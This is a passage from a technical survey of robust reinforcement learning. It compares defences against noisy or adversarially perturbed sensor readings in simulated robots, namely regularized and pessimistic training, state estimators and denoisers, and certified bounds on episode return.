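where a′ is the action the policy takes under worst-case noise, D(s) is the change in action probabilities in state s, and both averages are over the states of the noise-free run. The first term adds up the harm from individual wrong actions in those states. The second allows for the noisy run reaching different states. At γ = 0.99, it multiplies the average change in action by 19,800 times the largest advantage.

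RADIAL, an earlier method that trains the policy on the worst actions a false reading could cause, reduces the first term of the bound, and the SA regularizer reduces the second. Andam and colleagues prove a similar bound for WocaR-RL that also includes the SA regularizer as a term. These bounds explain why adding the regularizer to either method helps.

They also correct the constant in the 2020 bound from 2·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·max|R| to 2·max|R|/(1−γ)². The original is too low for a robot that earns 1 per step while standing and −1 per step after an irreversible fall. At γ = 0.5 and a very small D, the robot loses 8D, but the original bound is only 6D. At γ = 0.99, the correction only raises the constant from 19,802 to 20,000 times max|R|.

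Choosing the penalty's weight is another problem, and designers usually do it by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerance, such as a 20% loss of return, and adjust the weight during training, raising it when the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and lowering it otherwise. The table gives each method's return with clean readings and under the strongest of the 2,328 attacks. RaC marks the versions with an adjustable weight.

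| Method | HalfCheetah, limit 0.15 | Hopper, limit 0.075 | Walker2d, limit 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
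| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |

Adding the SA penalty improved the return under attack of both RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every robot. The adjustable weight gave the best return under attack on each robot, though the method it was combined with varied. Hopper remained difficult, as no method kept more than 57% of its clean return under attack. With clean readings, the method that had the highest return under attack on Hopper earned a quarter less than SA.

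Training with a tolerance does not guarantee that a policy's losses stay within it. With a tolerance of 20%, RaC-Radial lost 37% of its whole-episode return on HalfCheetah and 43% on Hopper. The training leaves out part of the bound and estimates the rest from recent experience. Each result also comes from a single policy, which Andam and colleagues selected because it did best under attack.

Training took two to three hours per policy, but finding the strongest attack took about 1,400 processor-hours for each method on each robot. A test that uses much less computation can easily miss that attack and make a policy look safer than it is.

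### Pessimism while learning and while acting

Pessimistic Q-learning prepares for the worst case by keeping a list of every state that could be the true one, given the readings and actions so far. For each action, it finds the lowest estimated return across these states, then picks the action whose lowest estimate is highest. The original 2024 version also uses this worst-case reasoning to update its estimates during training.

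Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, tested whether pessimism provides protection when used in the training updates or when used to choose actions. They trained one set of estimates with pessimistic updates and another with ordinary updates on data collected under attack, then ran each set with both the pessimistic and the ordinary rule for choosing actions.

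One test used a five-by-five grid in which the agent loses a point for each step, gains 10 for reaching the gold and loses 10 for hitting the bomb. A false reading can be off by one square, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The table gives average returns over 500 training runs. The worst case is the lowest return among 21 trained attackers and a run with no attack.

| Updates in training | Choice of action | No attack | Worst case |
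|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks | Ordinary | 7 | −969 |
| Ordinary, under attack | Ordinary | 7 | −950 |
| Ordinary, under attack | Pessimistic | −732 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Pessimistic | −687 | −744 |

Most of the protection came from choosing actions pessimistically. Pessimistic updates added a smaller gain, and training on attacked data with ordinary updates made almost no difference.

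The agent's returns without an attack were very poor because it was too cautious to reach the gold. Even with accurate readings, its list contained 3.6 possible squares on average, often including some next to the bomb. About 70% of its episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. In 268 of the 500 runs, the fully pessimistic agent did worse with no attack than against any attacker. False readings helped it in one respect, because contradictions between them ruled out more squares.

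A one-square error is large on such a small grid. With smaller errors on CartPole, where the maximum return is 500, pessimism had no clean cost:

| Method | No noise | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 500 | 291 | 300 |
| Pessimistic updates and actions | 500 | 484 | 459 |
| Ordinary updates under attack, ordinary actions | 418 | 131 | 134 |
| Ordinary DQN, pessimistic actions only | 500 | 500 | 500 |

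The last version needed no further training, but it did need the exact equations of motion and a known limit on the reading error. Each decision took about 34 times as long as with ordinary DQN, but still only about a millisecond. The errors in these tests were at most 0.05. In a smaller trial with errors of up to 0.15 in the pole's sensors, the protection failed, and the worst-case return was 9.

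### Are the policies too timid?

A common objection to worst-case training is that it gives up average reward to guard against an opponent that does not exist. The grid agent is an extreme example. In a milder one, a robot earns 100 points for taking a short path along a cliff and 80 for taking a detour. With ordinary sensor errors, it falls off the short path once in 100 trips and earns nothing on that trip, so the short path averages 99 points. An opponent who chose the sensor errors could make the robot fall every time, so worst-case training selects the detour, which earns 19 points less per trip on average.

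Results from Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, support the objection for HalfCheetah. They compared four methods under uniform random noise and under the strongest of four attacks, using discounted returns with γ = 0.99:

| Method | No noise | Random, up to 0.15 | Random, up to 0.20 | Strongest attack, 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 422 | 368 | 322 | 100 |
| SA-PPO | 349 | 351 | 349 | 340 |
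| ATLA-PPO | 346 | 340 | 328 | 174 |
| WocaR-PPO | 331 | 327 | 324 | 301 |

With clean readings, the robust methods earned 17% to 21% less than PPO. PPO stayed ahead with random errors of up to 0.15. At 0.20, SA-PPO clearly overtook it, and the other two methods earned about as much as PPO. Ordinary PPO was therefore the better choice on this task for a sensor with small random errors.

The loss in performance varies between tasks. In the 2020 experiments, SA-PPO got higher rewards than PPO on all three robots under random noise, and on Humanoid it also did so without noise. Zhang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalty can make training easier when there are many inputs. Worst-case training also doesn't always produce caution. The balancing robot, for example, needs a stronger response when errors are worst-case than when they are random.

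Discounted returns can also hide errors that accumulate late. In another test by Chen, Liu and Katz, an attack lowered SA-PPO's discounted return on Hopper by only 31 points but cut its reward over the whole episode from 3,203 to 1,198. With γ = 0.99, a fall after 300 steps hardly affects the discounted return. PPO's lead on HalfCheetah might therefore be smaller over a full episode.

Some needless caution arises because most of these methods allow for errors of the same size in every input at all times. Chen, Liu and Katz tested an ordinary PPO policy on Hopper by adding a constant 0.4 to one input at a time. The return stayed at about 3,500 when they changed the torso's angle, but fell to 1,094 when they changed its height and to 415 when they changed its speed of rotation. A uniform error limit small enough for the speed of rotation is therefore much smaller than the angle requires.

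The method calculates a separate limit on the error in each input in each state. The designer chooses the maximum acceptable loss of discounted return, and the method finds the widest limits that should keep the loss below that maximum. An input gets a narrow limit where a small error would quickly lead to worse actions, for example when the robot is about to fall. In 77% of 48 tests, the loss under the strongest of the four attacks stayed within the chosen maximum.

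The calculation has to account for how noise changes the states the robot reaches. When Chen, Liu and Katz removed the term that does this, PPO on HalfCheetah lost 285 points against a tolerance of 20, compared with 17 when the term was included. The difference is partly because the term also narrows the limits in general. But the result fits the pattern that a wrong action does more harm than its immediate effect suggests.

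So far, Chen, Liu and Katz have used these limits only to test finished policies. Training with them might keep policies from being needlessly cautious about sensors whose noise is harmless, but the limits depend on estimates of each action's value, which are unreliable early in training.

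## Estimating the true state before acting

The defences in the previous section change the policy but don't reduce the noise in its readings. Other methods put an estimator between the sensors and the policy. The estimator combines the latest reading with earlier readings, past actions or knowledge of how the robot moves, and passes the policy an estimate of the true state.

### The Kalman filter

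For a linear system with Gaussian noise of known size, the Kalman filter gives the smallest possible average squared error. Suppose random pushes act on the balancing robot, and that the pushes and the reading errors both have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The filter's current estimate is a lean of 2 degrees, with an error variance of 0.64, and the motors apply a correction of −1.2 degrees. One update then has three steps:

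- Predict: the new lean should be 1.1 × 2 − 1.2 = 1.0 degrees. The old error also grows by 10% and the push adds its own variance, so the error variance of the prediction is 1.21 × 0.64 + 1 = 1.77.
- Compare: the sensor reads 3.0 degrees, which is 2.0 more than predicted.
- Correct: the filter moves its estimate toward the reading by a share K = 1.77/(1.77 + 1) = 0.64 of the difference, which gives 1.0 + 0.64 × 2.0 = 2.28 degrees.

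The correction brings the error variance back to 0.64, so the next update uses the same K. The estimate's typical error is 0.8 degrees, compared with 1 degree for a single reading. K would be closer to 1 with a better sensor and smaller with weaker pushes.

The mean and variance describe the filter's belief. A Gaussian belief has only one peak, so it is inadequate for a robot that might be in either of two similar corridors. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes the usual alternative, a particle filter, which represents the belief as a finite set of candidate states.

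### Combining the filter with a controller

If the system is linear, the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic (proportional to squared deviations and squared actions), the best controller for perfect readings is also the best for noisy ones when it is applied to the Kalman estimate. This result, called the separation principle, lets a designer solve the estimation and control problems separately.

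For the balancing robot, the best response with perfect readings is k = 1.1, if large corrections aren't penalized. This cancels the whole estimated lean, so the filter always predicts zero lean for the next step, and its estimate is 0.64 times the latest reading. Together, the filter and controller multiply each reading by 1.1 × 0.64 = 0.70, the same response that training with noise produced in the previous section. Memory therefore adds nothing here, but it helps when a single reading leaves out something important, such as how fast the robot is tipping, or when readings go missing, provided enough still arrive to keep the estimation error finite.

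Outside this setting, treating the estimate as exact is not always best, but the bound by Bozkurt and colleagues shows that doing so can lose little performance on smooth tasks.

Combining a Kalman filter with a linear-quadratic controller can also make a system fragile. Ursu and Toader explain that, with perfect readings, the controller stays stable if its motors push at least half as hard as expected, with no upper limit. In 1978, John Doyle showed that once a Kalman filter is added, no margin of error is guaranteed. In one version of his two-variable example, the system becomes unstable if the motor is just over 1% stronger than the filter's model assumes. The filter uses that model to predict the effect of each action, so an error in the assumed motor strength makes its estimate wrong.

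Many combined controllers are much safer than this. The balancing robot would stay stable with motors at anything from about 15% to nearly three times their expected strength. But each design needs its own test. In loop transfer recovery, a later remedy, engineers design the filter as though the disturbances were larger than they are, so that it relies less on its model. This recovers much of the lost margin but makes the estimate noisier.

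### Memory inside the policy

The simplest learned approach is to give the policy a stack of recent readings, as Duke Humanoid V2 does with its last 20 readings. The policy outputs an action, and any estimate of the state stays implicit in the network.

Suppose joint-angle readings arrive 50 times a second with independent errors of standard deviation 0.01 radians. A speed calculated from two successive readings has a typical error of 0.7 radians per second. Fitting a straight line to 20 readings reduces this to 0.02 if the speed stays constant for the whole 0.4 seconds. If the speed changes, as it does at every footstep, a long fit lags behind the true speed. A stack also omits any information older than its first reading, but a bad reading affects the input for at most 20 steps.

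A recurrent policy uses a memory vector instead of a fixed window of readings. At each step, its network combines this vector with the new reading, and often the last action, to produce an action and update the memory. The network can learn what to remember by training on the return alone, without any record of the true states. But a bad reading can stay in the memory, and the noise in training determines how much weight the network learns to give its readings. The MEMBOT results also showed that memory doesn't guarantee success when many readings are missing.

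Some recurrent networks explicitly track a belief about the true state. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024), the original version of the pessimistic method in the previous section, uses a recurrent particle filter to generate its list of possible true states. Training on a grid task with continuous positions took about nine hours, longer than for SA-DQN or the DQN version of WocaR-RL.

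### Detecting and replacing bad readings

An estimator can also be a separate network placed in front of a trained policy. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, used two recurrent networks, a detector and a denoiser. The detector learns to reproduce normal sequences of readings and raises an alarm when any part of its output differs too much from its input. The denoiser then replaces the reading with its estimate of the true one. It learns from pairs of true and altered readings made by attacking recorded data, so training it does not risk a robot falling.

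The table gives results for policies trained with TD3. The worst attack is the most damaging of four.

| Robot, noise limit | No attack, with defence | Share of original return kept | Worst attack, no defence | Worst attack, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,506 | 97% | 267 | 2,219 |
| Walker2d, 0.1 | 4,712 | 100% | 187 | 4,005 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.15 | 8,935 | 91% | 1,017 | 8,174 |
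| Ant, 0.15 | 5,804 | 100% | −893 | 2,137 |
| Humanoid, 0.15 | 5,438 | 98% | 420 | 4,042 |

The defence barely reduces performance when there is no attack, because the denoiser rarely intervenes. The paper calls its protection comparable to that of ATLA because the defended policies had the higher worst-case return in five of ten comparisons. But in four of those five, the defended policy used TD3, while ATLA uses PPO. When the defended policy also used PPO, it beat ATLA on only one of five robots.

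These attackers did not know about the defence. When Xiong and colleagues attacked the detector, denoiser and policy together, the return changed by between −28% and +63%. An attacker who knows more can always reuse the old attack, so the large increases suggest that the search for new attacks was weak and that the true worst-case return is lower than reported.

### DMBP and repeated denoising

*DMBP* (diffusion model-based predictor; Yang and Xu, 2024) uses a diffusion model as the estimator. Diffusion models learn to predict the noise in a corrupted example, then remove it in small steps. DMBP estimates the current state from the noisy reading, the last action and its own estimates from the last four time steps. It then passes the new estimate to a policy trained on recorded data.

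In ordinary training, the network receives true past states from the recordings, but in use it receives its own past estimates, so an error at one step gives it an unfamiliar input at the next. Yang and Xu therefore train on short stretches of a recording. The network starts each stretch with true past states and uses its own estimates after that, and the loss adds up its errors over all the steps. DAgger applies the same idea to imitation learning.

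This change made a large difference on Hopper. With ordinary training, the estimates drifted far from the true states, and the drift grew as training continued. With stretches of six steps, an occasional error no longer ruined the later estimates, and longer stretches gave almost no further benefit.

The next table shows scores for one type of policy, Diffusion QL, under Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 100 matches an expert. "Mixed" recordings come from a policy that was still learning.

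| Robot and recordings | No noise | Noise | Noise, with DMBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 92.9 | 3.3 | 39.8 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 47.7 | 30.1 | 45.6 |
| Hopper, expert | 104.9 | 24.0 | 56.1 |
| Hopper, mixed | 95.7 | 25.9 | 85.9 |
| Walker2d, expert | 109.6 | 93.3 | 109.1 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 93.1 | 59.6 | 92.6 |

DMBP recovered most of the lost performance when trained on mixed recordings, but much less when trained on expert recordings of HalfCheetah and Hopper. A likely reason is that an expert visits few states, so one poor estimate can take both the policy and the estimator outside their training data.

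DMBP also needs clean recordings for training, as *ADG* (2025) points out, and its derivation assumes that the first state of each episode is known exactly. A persistent offset breaks this assumption. *Forecasting in Offline Reinforcement Learning for Non-stationary Environments* (Ada, Martius and colleagues, 2025) studied such offsets in simulated mazes where the position reading was off by a different unknown amount in each episode. A forecasting model predicted the offset from those in earlier episodes. In a medium-sized maze, the policy scored 10.0 with no correction and 37.2 when it subtracted the predicted offset. Adding DMBP to the forecast did not help there (34.6), though it helped somewhat in a larger maze.

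Their own method, FORL, scored 74.1. Its diffusion model takes in only actions and changes in the readings, which a constant offset does not affect. If the robot moves north three steps and hits a wall, for example, it must have started three steps south of a wall. The model generates positions that fit this history, and FORL picks the forecasts that agree best with them. The method is less useful where movement reveals little about position. On a simulated kitchen task, it scored 21.3, compared with 18.1 for subtracting the forecast.

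### Rejecting surprising sensors

Dreamer's world model updates its estimate of the state much as a Kalman filter does, but with learned networks. It uses its memory and the last action to predict a probability distribution for a compressed summary of the next observation. When the observation arrives, another network produces a corrected distribution, and the policy acts on a sample from it together with the memory. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions is called surprise, and it is zero if the observation doesn't change the predicted distribution.

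*World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, 2025) uses surprise to find faulty sensors. The method calculates the surprise from each sensor alone, then removes sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising, and keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. For seven sensors, this requires about 14 evaluations of the model instead of the 128 needed to test every combination. During training, the method hides random sensors so that a missing sensor does not itself cause surprise.

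In simulated driving with up to five faulty sensors, this method generally scored highest, while ordinary Dreamer's scores often fell to near or below zero. Delayed images were harder to handle, and performance declined steadily as the delay grew. The tests always left at least one sensor working correctly, which a real car cannot count on in thick fog.

With a single camera there is nothing to switch to. The method then rejects an image if the world model reconstructs it unusually badly, and runs on predictions until it accepts another. Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried two other rejection rules on a four-lane road with 75% of the images corrupted. One used surprise, and the other used a classifier trained to recognize Gaussian noise:

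| Rejection rule | Gaussian noise | Colour fringes | Jitter | Glare | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |
| Surprise | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |

The classifier did much better than surprise on the noise it had trained on and on blocked views, but failed badly on the other three. Surprise assumes no particular kind of noise, and its scores were modest but never negative.

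One method for lightly corrupted images blended the image with the model's prediction, much as a Kalman filter does. It scored higher than a standard image-restoration network in nine of ten comparisons, although scores varied widely between runs.

### Repairing each image separately

Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations*, repair each image on its own, which avoids feeding estimates back. Their method, ACO-MoE, selects one of nine repair networks for each image and outputs a repaired version with everything except the robot and the task's objects blanked out. In their simulated tests, each image has one of seven problems, such as rain, motion blur or low light, and the problem changes every five decisions on average.

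Over eight tasks, the degraded images cut the average return of a DreamerV3 policy from 769 to 562, and ACO-MoE raised it to 730, recovering 81% of the loss. The image filter in the LIBERO-MAX trial closed only about a quarter of the gap in success rates, but ACO-MoE had the advantage of training on the same seven kinds of degradation used in its test. On six kinds it had not trained on, ACO-MoE kept 70% to 97% of the clean return.

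The improvement varied widely between tasks. On cheetah running, the return rose from 13 to 699, close to the 749 achieved with clean images. On a task where a finger spins an object, it rose only from 483 to 489, compared with 543 for clean images. Removing the background mattered more than repairing the colours. When Fang and colleagues trained the system without the part that learns to find the foreground, its return fell by 27% to 84% on seven of the eight tasks.

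They also tested a version that repairs the full image on a real robot arm, with 20 attempts per condition:

| Condition | Cube into box, no repair | Cube into box, repaired | Cup onto coaster, no repair | Cup onto coaster, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Added motion blur | 1 | 19 | 2 | 16 |
| Dim room, added noise | 0 | 18 | 0 | 15 |

Rain, snow, haze, noise and compression had hardly changed this policy's actions in an open-loop test on recorded images, so the researchers tested the arm mainly under blur and low light. The policy could also cope with some low light without repair, succeeding in at least eight of ten attempts under strong artificial darkening.

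Because ACO-MoE has no memory, a bad repair cannot affect the next one, and switching rapidly between image problems did no harm. Its average return was 730 with switching and 719 when one problem lasted the whole episode. But it cannot use earlier images to recover an object that is completely hidden in the current one. It would also probably not alter a sharp image from a camera that had been knocked sideways.

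### When an estimate reinforces its own error

An estimator with memory adds a second loop to the system. In the balancing robot's filter, part of each old estimation error survives into the next estimate:

error(t+1) = 1.1 · (1 − K) · error(t) + new errors

With K = 0.64, the factor is 0.40 and old errors disappear quickly. If K is below 0.09, the factor exceeds 1 and the estimate drifts away from the true state even though readings keep arriving. K never falls that low for this robot in a Kalman filter with the right equation of motion. But if the filter is built on the wrong assumption that the robot settles by itself and is never pushed, K falls toward zero and the estimate stops responding to the readings. A learned estimator can fail in the same way if it relies too heavily on its past estimates, and DMBP's training over several steps helps to prevent this.

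A wrong noise model can also do harm without causing runaway drift. Suppose the designer assumes that there are no pushes, but the pushes and the reading errors both have standard deviation σ. The filter sets K to 0.17 and calculates that its typical error is 0.42σ, when it is actually 2.0σ, twice that of an unfiltered reading. A constant offset δ in the readings shifts this filter's estimate by 1.9δ, and even with K = 0.64 the shift is 1.06δ. A filter can remove the offset if the designer anticipates it and includes it in the model as an unknown.

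The policy's actions can strengthen a false belief further, as the hand's movements did in Malili's experiment.

Surprise alone is not enough to tell whether the sensor or the estimate is wrong. Suppose a car has moved into the right lane but its world model still places it in the left. The working cameras produce high surprise, while a frozen camera that still shows the left lane produces little, so a rule that keeps the least surprising sensors would discard the working ones. The single-camera method of Zollicoffer and colleagues reduces this risk by reconstructing each image without the model's memory of the episode. It also resets that memory when it accepts an image after a period of relying on predictions, because those predictions may have drifted.

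*Dynamic Correction of Erroneous State Estimates via Diffusion Bayesian Exploration* (2025) treats the same conflict as a sign that the estimate is wrong. An ordinary particle filter can only reweight its candidate states, so it cannot recover if none of them is close to the truth. When the readings contradict the belief, this method spreads the candidates more widely and keeps new ones that fit the data. This helps when the estimate is wrong, but if the sensor is at fault, it moves the belief toward the false readings.

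Choosing actions that keep the estimate accurate can also limit drift. *Belief-Space Planning with Planner-Conditioned Estimator Error under Intermittent Observations* (2026) models how the estimation error grows between corrections as a function of the planned commands. A planner can then calculate the expected error for each candidate plan before choosing one.

### Costs compared with robust training

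An estimator adds computation to every decision, whereas a robustly trained policy usually needs no more than an ordinary one. DMBP runs a ten-step denoising process 50 times in parallel and averages the results, so each decision requires 500 network evaluations. In simulation, ACO-MoE took 20.5 milliseconds per image on a fast graphics card, longer than the 20 milliseconds available per decision to a robot that makes 50 decisions a second. An optimized version for the real arm repaired two images in 1.3 milliseconds, about 1% of the time the policy needed.

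Smoothing also delays the policy's response, however fast the computer is. If the balancing robot acts on the average of its last 11 readings, that average lags about five steps behind a steadily changing lean. The largest response that keeps the robot stable then falls from 2.1 to about 0.30. A Kalman filter avoids most of this lag by predicting the effect of each action, but it needs a model of the robot. Learned estimators need clean recordings or pairs of clean and corrupted readings. Robust training needs neither, but usually needs a simulator and a new training run for each policy.

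One estimator can serve several existing policies. Yang and Xu used the same DMBP with five types of policy. An estimator that intervenes only when the readings look wrong also has little effect on performance when they are accurate, whereas robust training can make a policy cautious all the time.

The two approaches can work well together. In the larger maze with unknown offsets, Ada and colleagues tested FORL with an ordinary policy and with RORL, a policy trained to respond smoothly to small changes in its readings. RORL alone scored 2.8, the ordinary policy with FORL scored 38.8, and RORL with FORL scored 71.9. Smoothness alone did not protect against a large offset, but it may have helped the policy tolerate the smaller errors remaining in FORL's estimates. RORL may also be the better policy in this maze even without offsets, but the comparison does not include that score.

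## Guarantees for a whole episode

An attack can show that a policy is fragile, but failing to find a damaging attack does not prove that none exists. There may be a more damaging opponent than any of the 2,328 trained ones that Andam and colleagues used. A certificate avoids this problem by proving a lower limit on performance that holds for all noise up to a stated size.

### When one step fails

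A per-step certificate proves that no permitted observation error changes the policy's action in a given state. SortRL, for example, provides one whenever the best action scores more than 2ε above the next best. An episode certificate proves that the return stays above some limit.

If the task has no randomness and a per-step certificate holds at every step of the noise-free run, the noisy run is identical and the return doesn't change. If the certificate fails at even one step, this argument no longer covers the rest of the run. Suppose a robot earns a point per step for 1,000 steps, and the certificate holds at every step except the tenth. Noise at that step can change the action and take the robot off the noise-free path. The certificates for steps 11 to 1,000 apply to states that it may now never visit. If rewards are never negative, the proof guarantees only the nine points earned before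 the tenth action, although 99.9% of the steps have a certificate. In practice the robot might rejoin its path at once and lose almost nothing.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, calculated per-step certificates for DQN policies. Their method averages the network's estimated returns over 10,000 noisy copies of each reading, so that the estimates change smoothly as the reading changes. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two highest averages, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The action cannot change if the reading error is smaller than

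r = (σ/2) · [Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The size of an error is the square root of the sum of its squared values over all inputs. With σ = 0.1 and averages of 0.7 and 0.6, r is 0.014. Increasing σ raises the first factor but also brings the averages closer together, so r is largest at an intermediate σ.

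In Pong, r was small while the ball moved toward the other player and rose quickly as the ball approached the policy's paddle. When the choice of movement hardly matters, the estimates are nearly equal and the certificate is weak. Per-step certificates therefore tend to fail where a wrong action does the least harm, and an episode certificate can hold despite these failures.

### Smoothing a policy

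Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certify the return directly. They adapt randomized smoothing, a method from image classification. The designer adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the policy receives it, both in training and in use. Running many episodes without an opponent then gives an estimate of p, the probability that the return reaches a chosen target. With an opponent, the theorem guarantees that this probability is at least

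Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

The opponent has a budget B for the whole episode. The square root of the sum of the squared errors it adds, over all inputs and steps, cannot exceed B. The opponent may use the budget on one decisive reading or spread it over many.

The added noise protects the policy by masking small errors. If a reading already varies by σ, a much smaller shift hardly changes the probability of any outcome. But the policy has to work with noisier readings even when there is no opponent. The proof makes no assumptions about the network or the environment, so the method also works with images.

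### Opponents that adapt

In classification, the noisy copies of an image form a Gaussian cloud, and altering the image shifts the whole cloud. The formula above follows from the overlap between the original and shifted clouds. The same proof would work for a policy if the opponent chose all its errors before the episode began, because the episode's readings could then count as one long input.

A real opponent can observe the policy's actions before choosing its next shift. Suppose the first action reveals whether the noise on the first reading was positive or negative. The opponent could then shift the second reading up in one case and down in the other. Half of the possible reading pairs would move up and the other half down, so no single shift would describe the change and the overlap calculation would fail. Wu and colleagues, who also smooth whole episodes in one of their methods, acknowledge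 that their proof does not cover an opponent that adapts.

Kumar and colleagues use the episode budget to repair the proof. They first show that an opponent gains nothing by choosing at random. Then they work backward from the last step. Gaussian noise is the same in every direction, so in the worst case only the total size of the remaining errors matters, not their direction or how the opponent divides them between steps. They can therefore move the last error one step earlier without changing the total. Repeating this puts the whole budget into a single number in the first reading. The opponent then has nothing to adapt to, so the classifier's formula applies. This simplified opponent gives the lowest probability of success possible in any task with the same p, though it may not be the strongest opponent in a particular task.

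The theorem also closes the gap in CROP's proof. Wu and colleagues limit each reading's error to ε, so the total over H steps is at most ε√H. Setting B = ε√H in the theorem gives their formula, now valid against opponents that adapt.

### A worked certificate

Suppose a robot attempts a 100-step walk. With σ = 0.2, it succeeds in 9,700 of 10,000 episodes without an opponent, so the designer can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.967. If each reading error is at most 0.02, then B = 0.02 × √100 = 0.2 and B/σ = 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.967) is 1.84, the certified success rate is Φ(1.84 − 1) = Φ(0.84), or 80%.

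For longer walks the certificate weakens, even if p stays the same:

| Steps | Budget B | Certified success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 400 | 0.4 | 44% |
| 1,600 | 0.8 | 1.5% |

When the return can take many values, the designer applies the theorem to each possible target and combines the results. In CartPole, the policy earns a point for every step the pole stays up. If B/σ is 1 and the pole stays up for all 200 steps with probability 0.967, the policy has at least an 80% chance of earning each point, so its average return is at least 160.

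For small errors, the certified loss in average return is about 0.4·ε√H/σ times the range of possible returns. If that range is proportional to H, the loss grows as H^1.5, slower than the H² growth of the SA-MDP bound.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, Freeway, one round of Pong (about 100 steps) and Mountain Car, in which a car has up to 999 steps to reach its destination. On CartPole and Pong, the certified return of the smoothed policies was higher than the measured return of ordinary policies under attack. The smoothed policies did much better under attack than their certificates guaranteed. This may be because the certificates are loose, or because the attack was weak, since an attacker cannot predict the fresh noise in each reading.

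The certificate was useless for a full game of Pong, played to 21 goals. The theorem must hold even for tasks in which one error ruins every later reward, whereas an error in Pong has little effect beyond the current round. No better formula exists for tasks in general, since Kumar and colleagues give a one-step task that reaches the limit exactly. A tighter certificate for a long task would have to use the closed loop's ability to recover from errors.

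### Searching every path

Another of CROP's methods does take recovery into account. It calculates which actions an error of size ε could cause in the starting state, tries each of them in the simulator, and repeats this from every state it reaches. The lowest return on any path is the certificate. It holds even against opponents that adapt, and a harmless wrong action doesn't lower it. On Freeway, the certificate often equalled the return under an actual attack, so in those cases it was tight.

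The search needs a deterministic simulator that can return to earlier states, and its result applies to only one starting state. The number of paths can also grow exponentially. With two possible actions at every step, there are 1,024 paths after ten steps and about 10⁶⁰ after 200. Wu and colleagues searched 200 steps of Freeway and Pong by dropping any path that had already earned as much as the lowest-earning complete path. This pruning works less well when almost every step earns a reward, so they searched only ten steps of CartPole and of a driving task. The searches took from a few hours to five days. Smoothing whole episodes handled 500 steps, usually within three hours.

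The certificates from the search can also be wrong, because each state's calculation relies on random samples and has up to a 5% chance of error. If an opponent can change the action in ten of the states searched, the guaranteed chance that all ten calculations are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Reducing the allowed chance of error to 0.01% per state would raise this to 99% even for 100 states, but would make the margin for sampling error about 75% wider.

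### Certificates that count risk

An average return can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, certify a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes:

(1/β) · ln E[exp(βX)]

X is the return and β is a negative number. Suppose a policy earns 10 points in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth. Its average return is 9, but with β = −0.6 this measure is 3.8, which is lower than the value of 5 for a policy that always earns 5. As β approaches zero, the measure approaches the ordinary average.

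The method also adds Gaussian noise to the readings. It considers every probability distribution over episodes that is close enough to the one without an opponent, instead of searching through possible reading errors. This set includes every distribution that the permitted errors can cause, as well as others, so its worst case is a valid lower limit. Finding the worst case reduces to choosing two numbers. Any choice gives a valid limit, so the method chooses them using a small sample of episodes, then calculates the limit from a larger sample with 99% confidence.

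Li and colleagues assume that the opponent alters only the first reading. Kumar and colleagues remove this assumption by proving that errors spread over the episode, with the same total budget, cannot change the probability of any outcome by more than the formula allows. The budget therefore still has to grow with the horizon as √H if the error per reading is fixed.

The experiments covered CartPole, a simulated moon lander, and a machine that wears out and needs repairs. Policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certificates than policies trained on the average return, especially for large budgets. For the lander, certificates improved as the training value of β went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. A possible explanation comes from the machine task, where a cautious policy repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a misread state is less likely to make it skip a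 repair. Too much caution, however, leads to needless repairs.

The lander results for large budgets are less informative than they seem. The added noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but the budgets went up to 1. At a budget of 0.3, the method already allows for an opponent that moves 99.7% of the probability to the worst episodes, so the guaranteed return is close to the lowest possible. Li and colleagues did not attack the policies, so we don't know how loose the certificates are.

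### The largest error a policy tolerates

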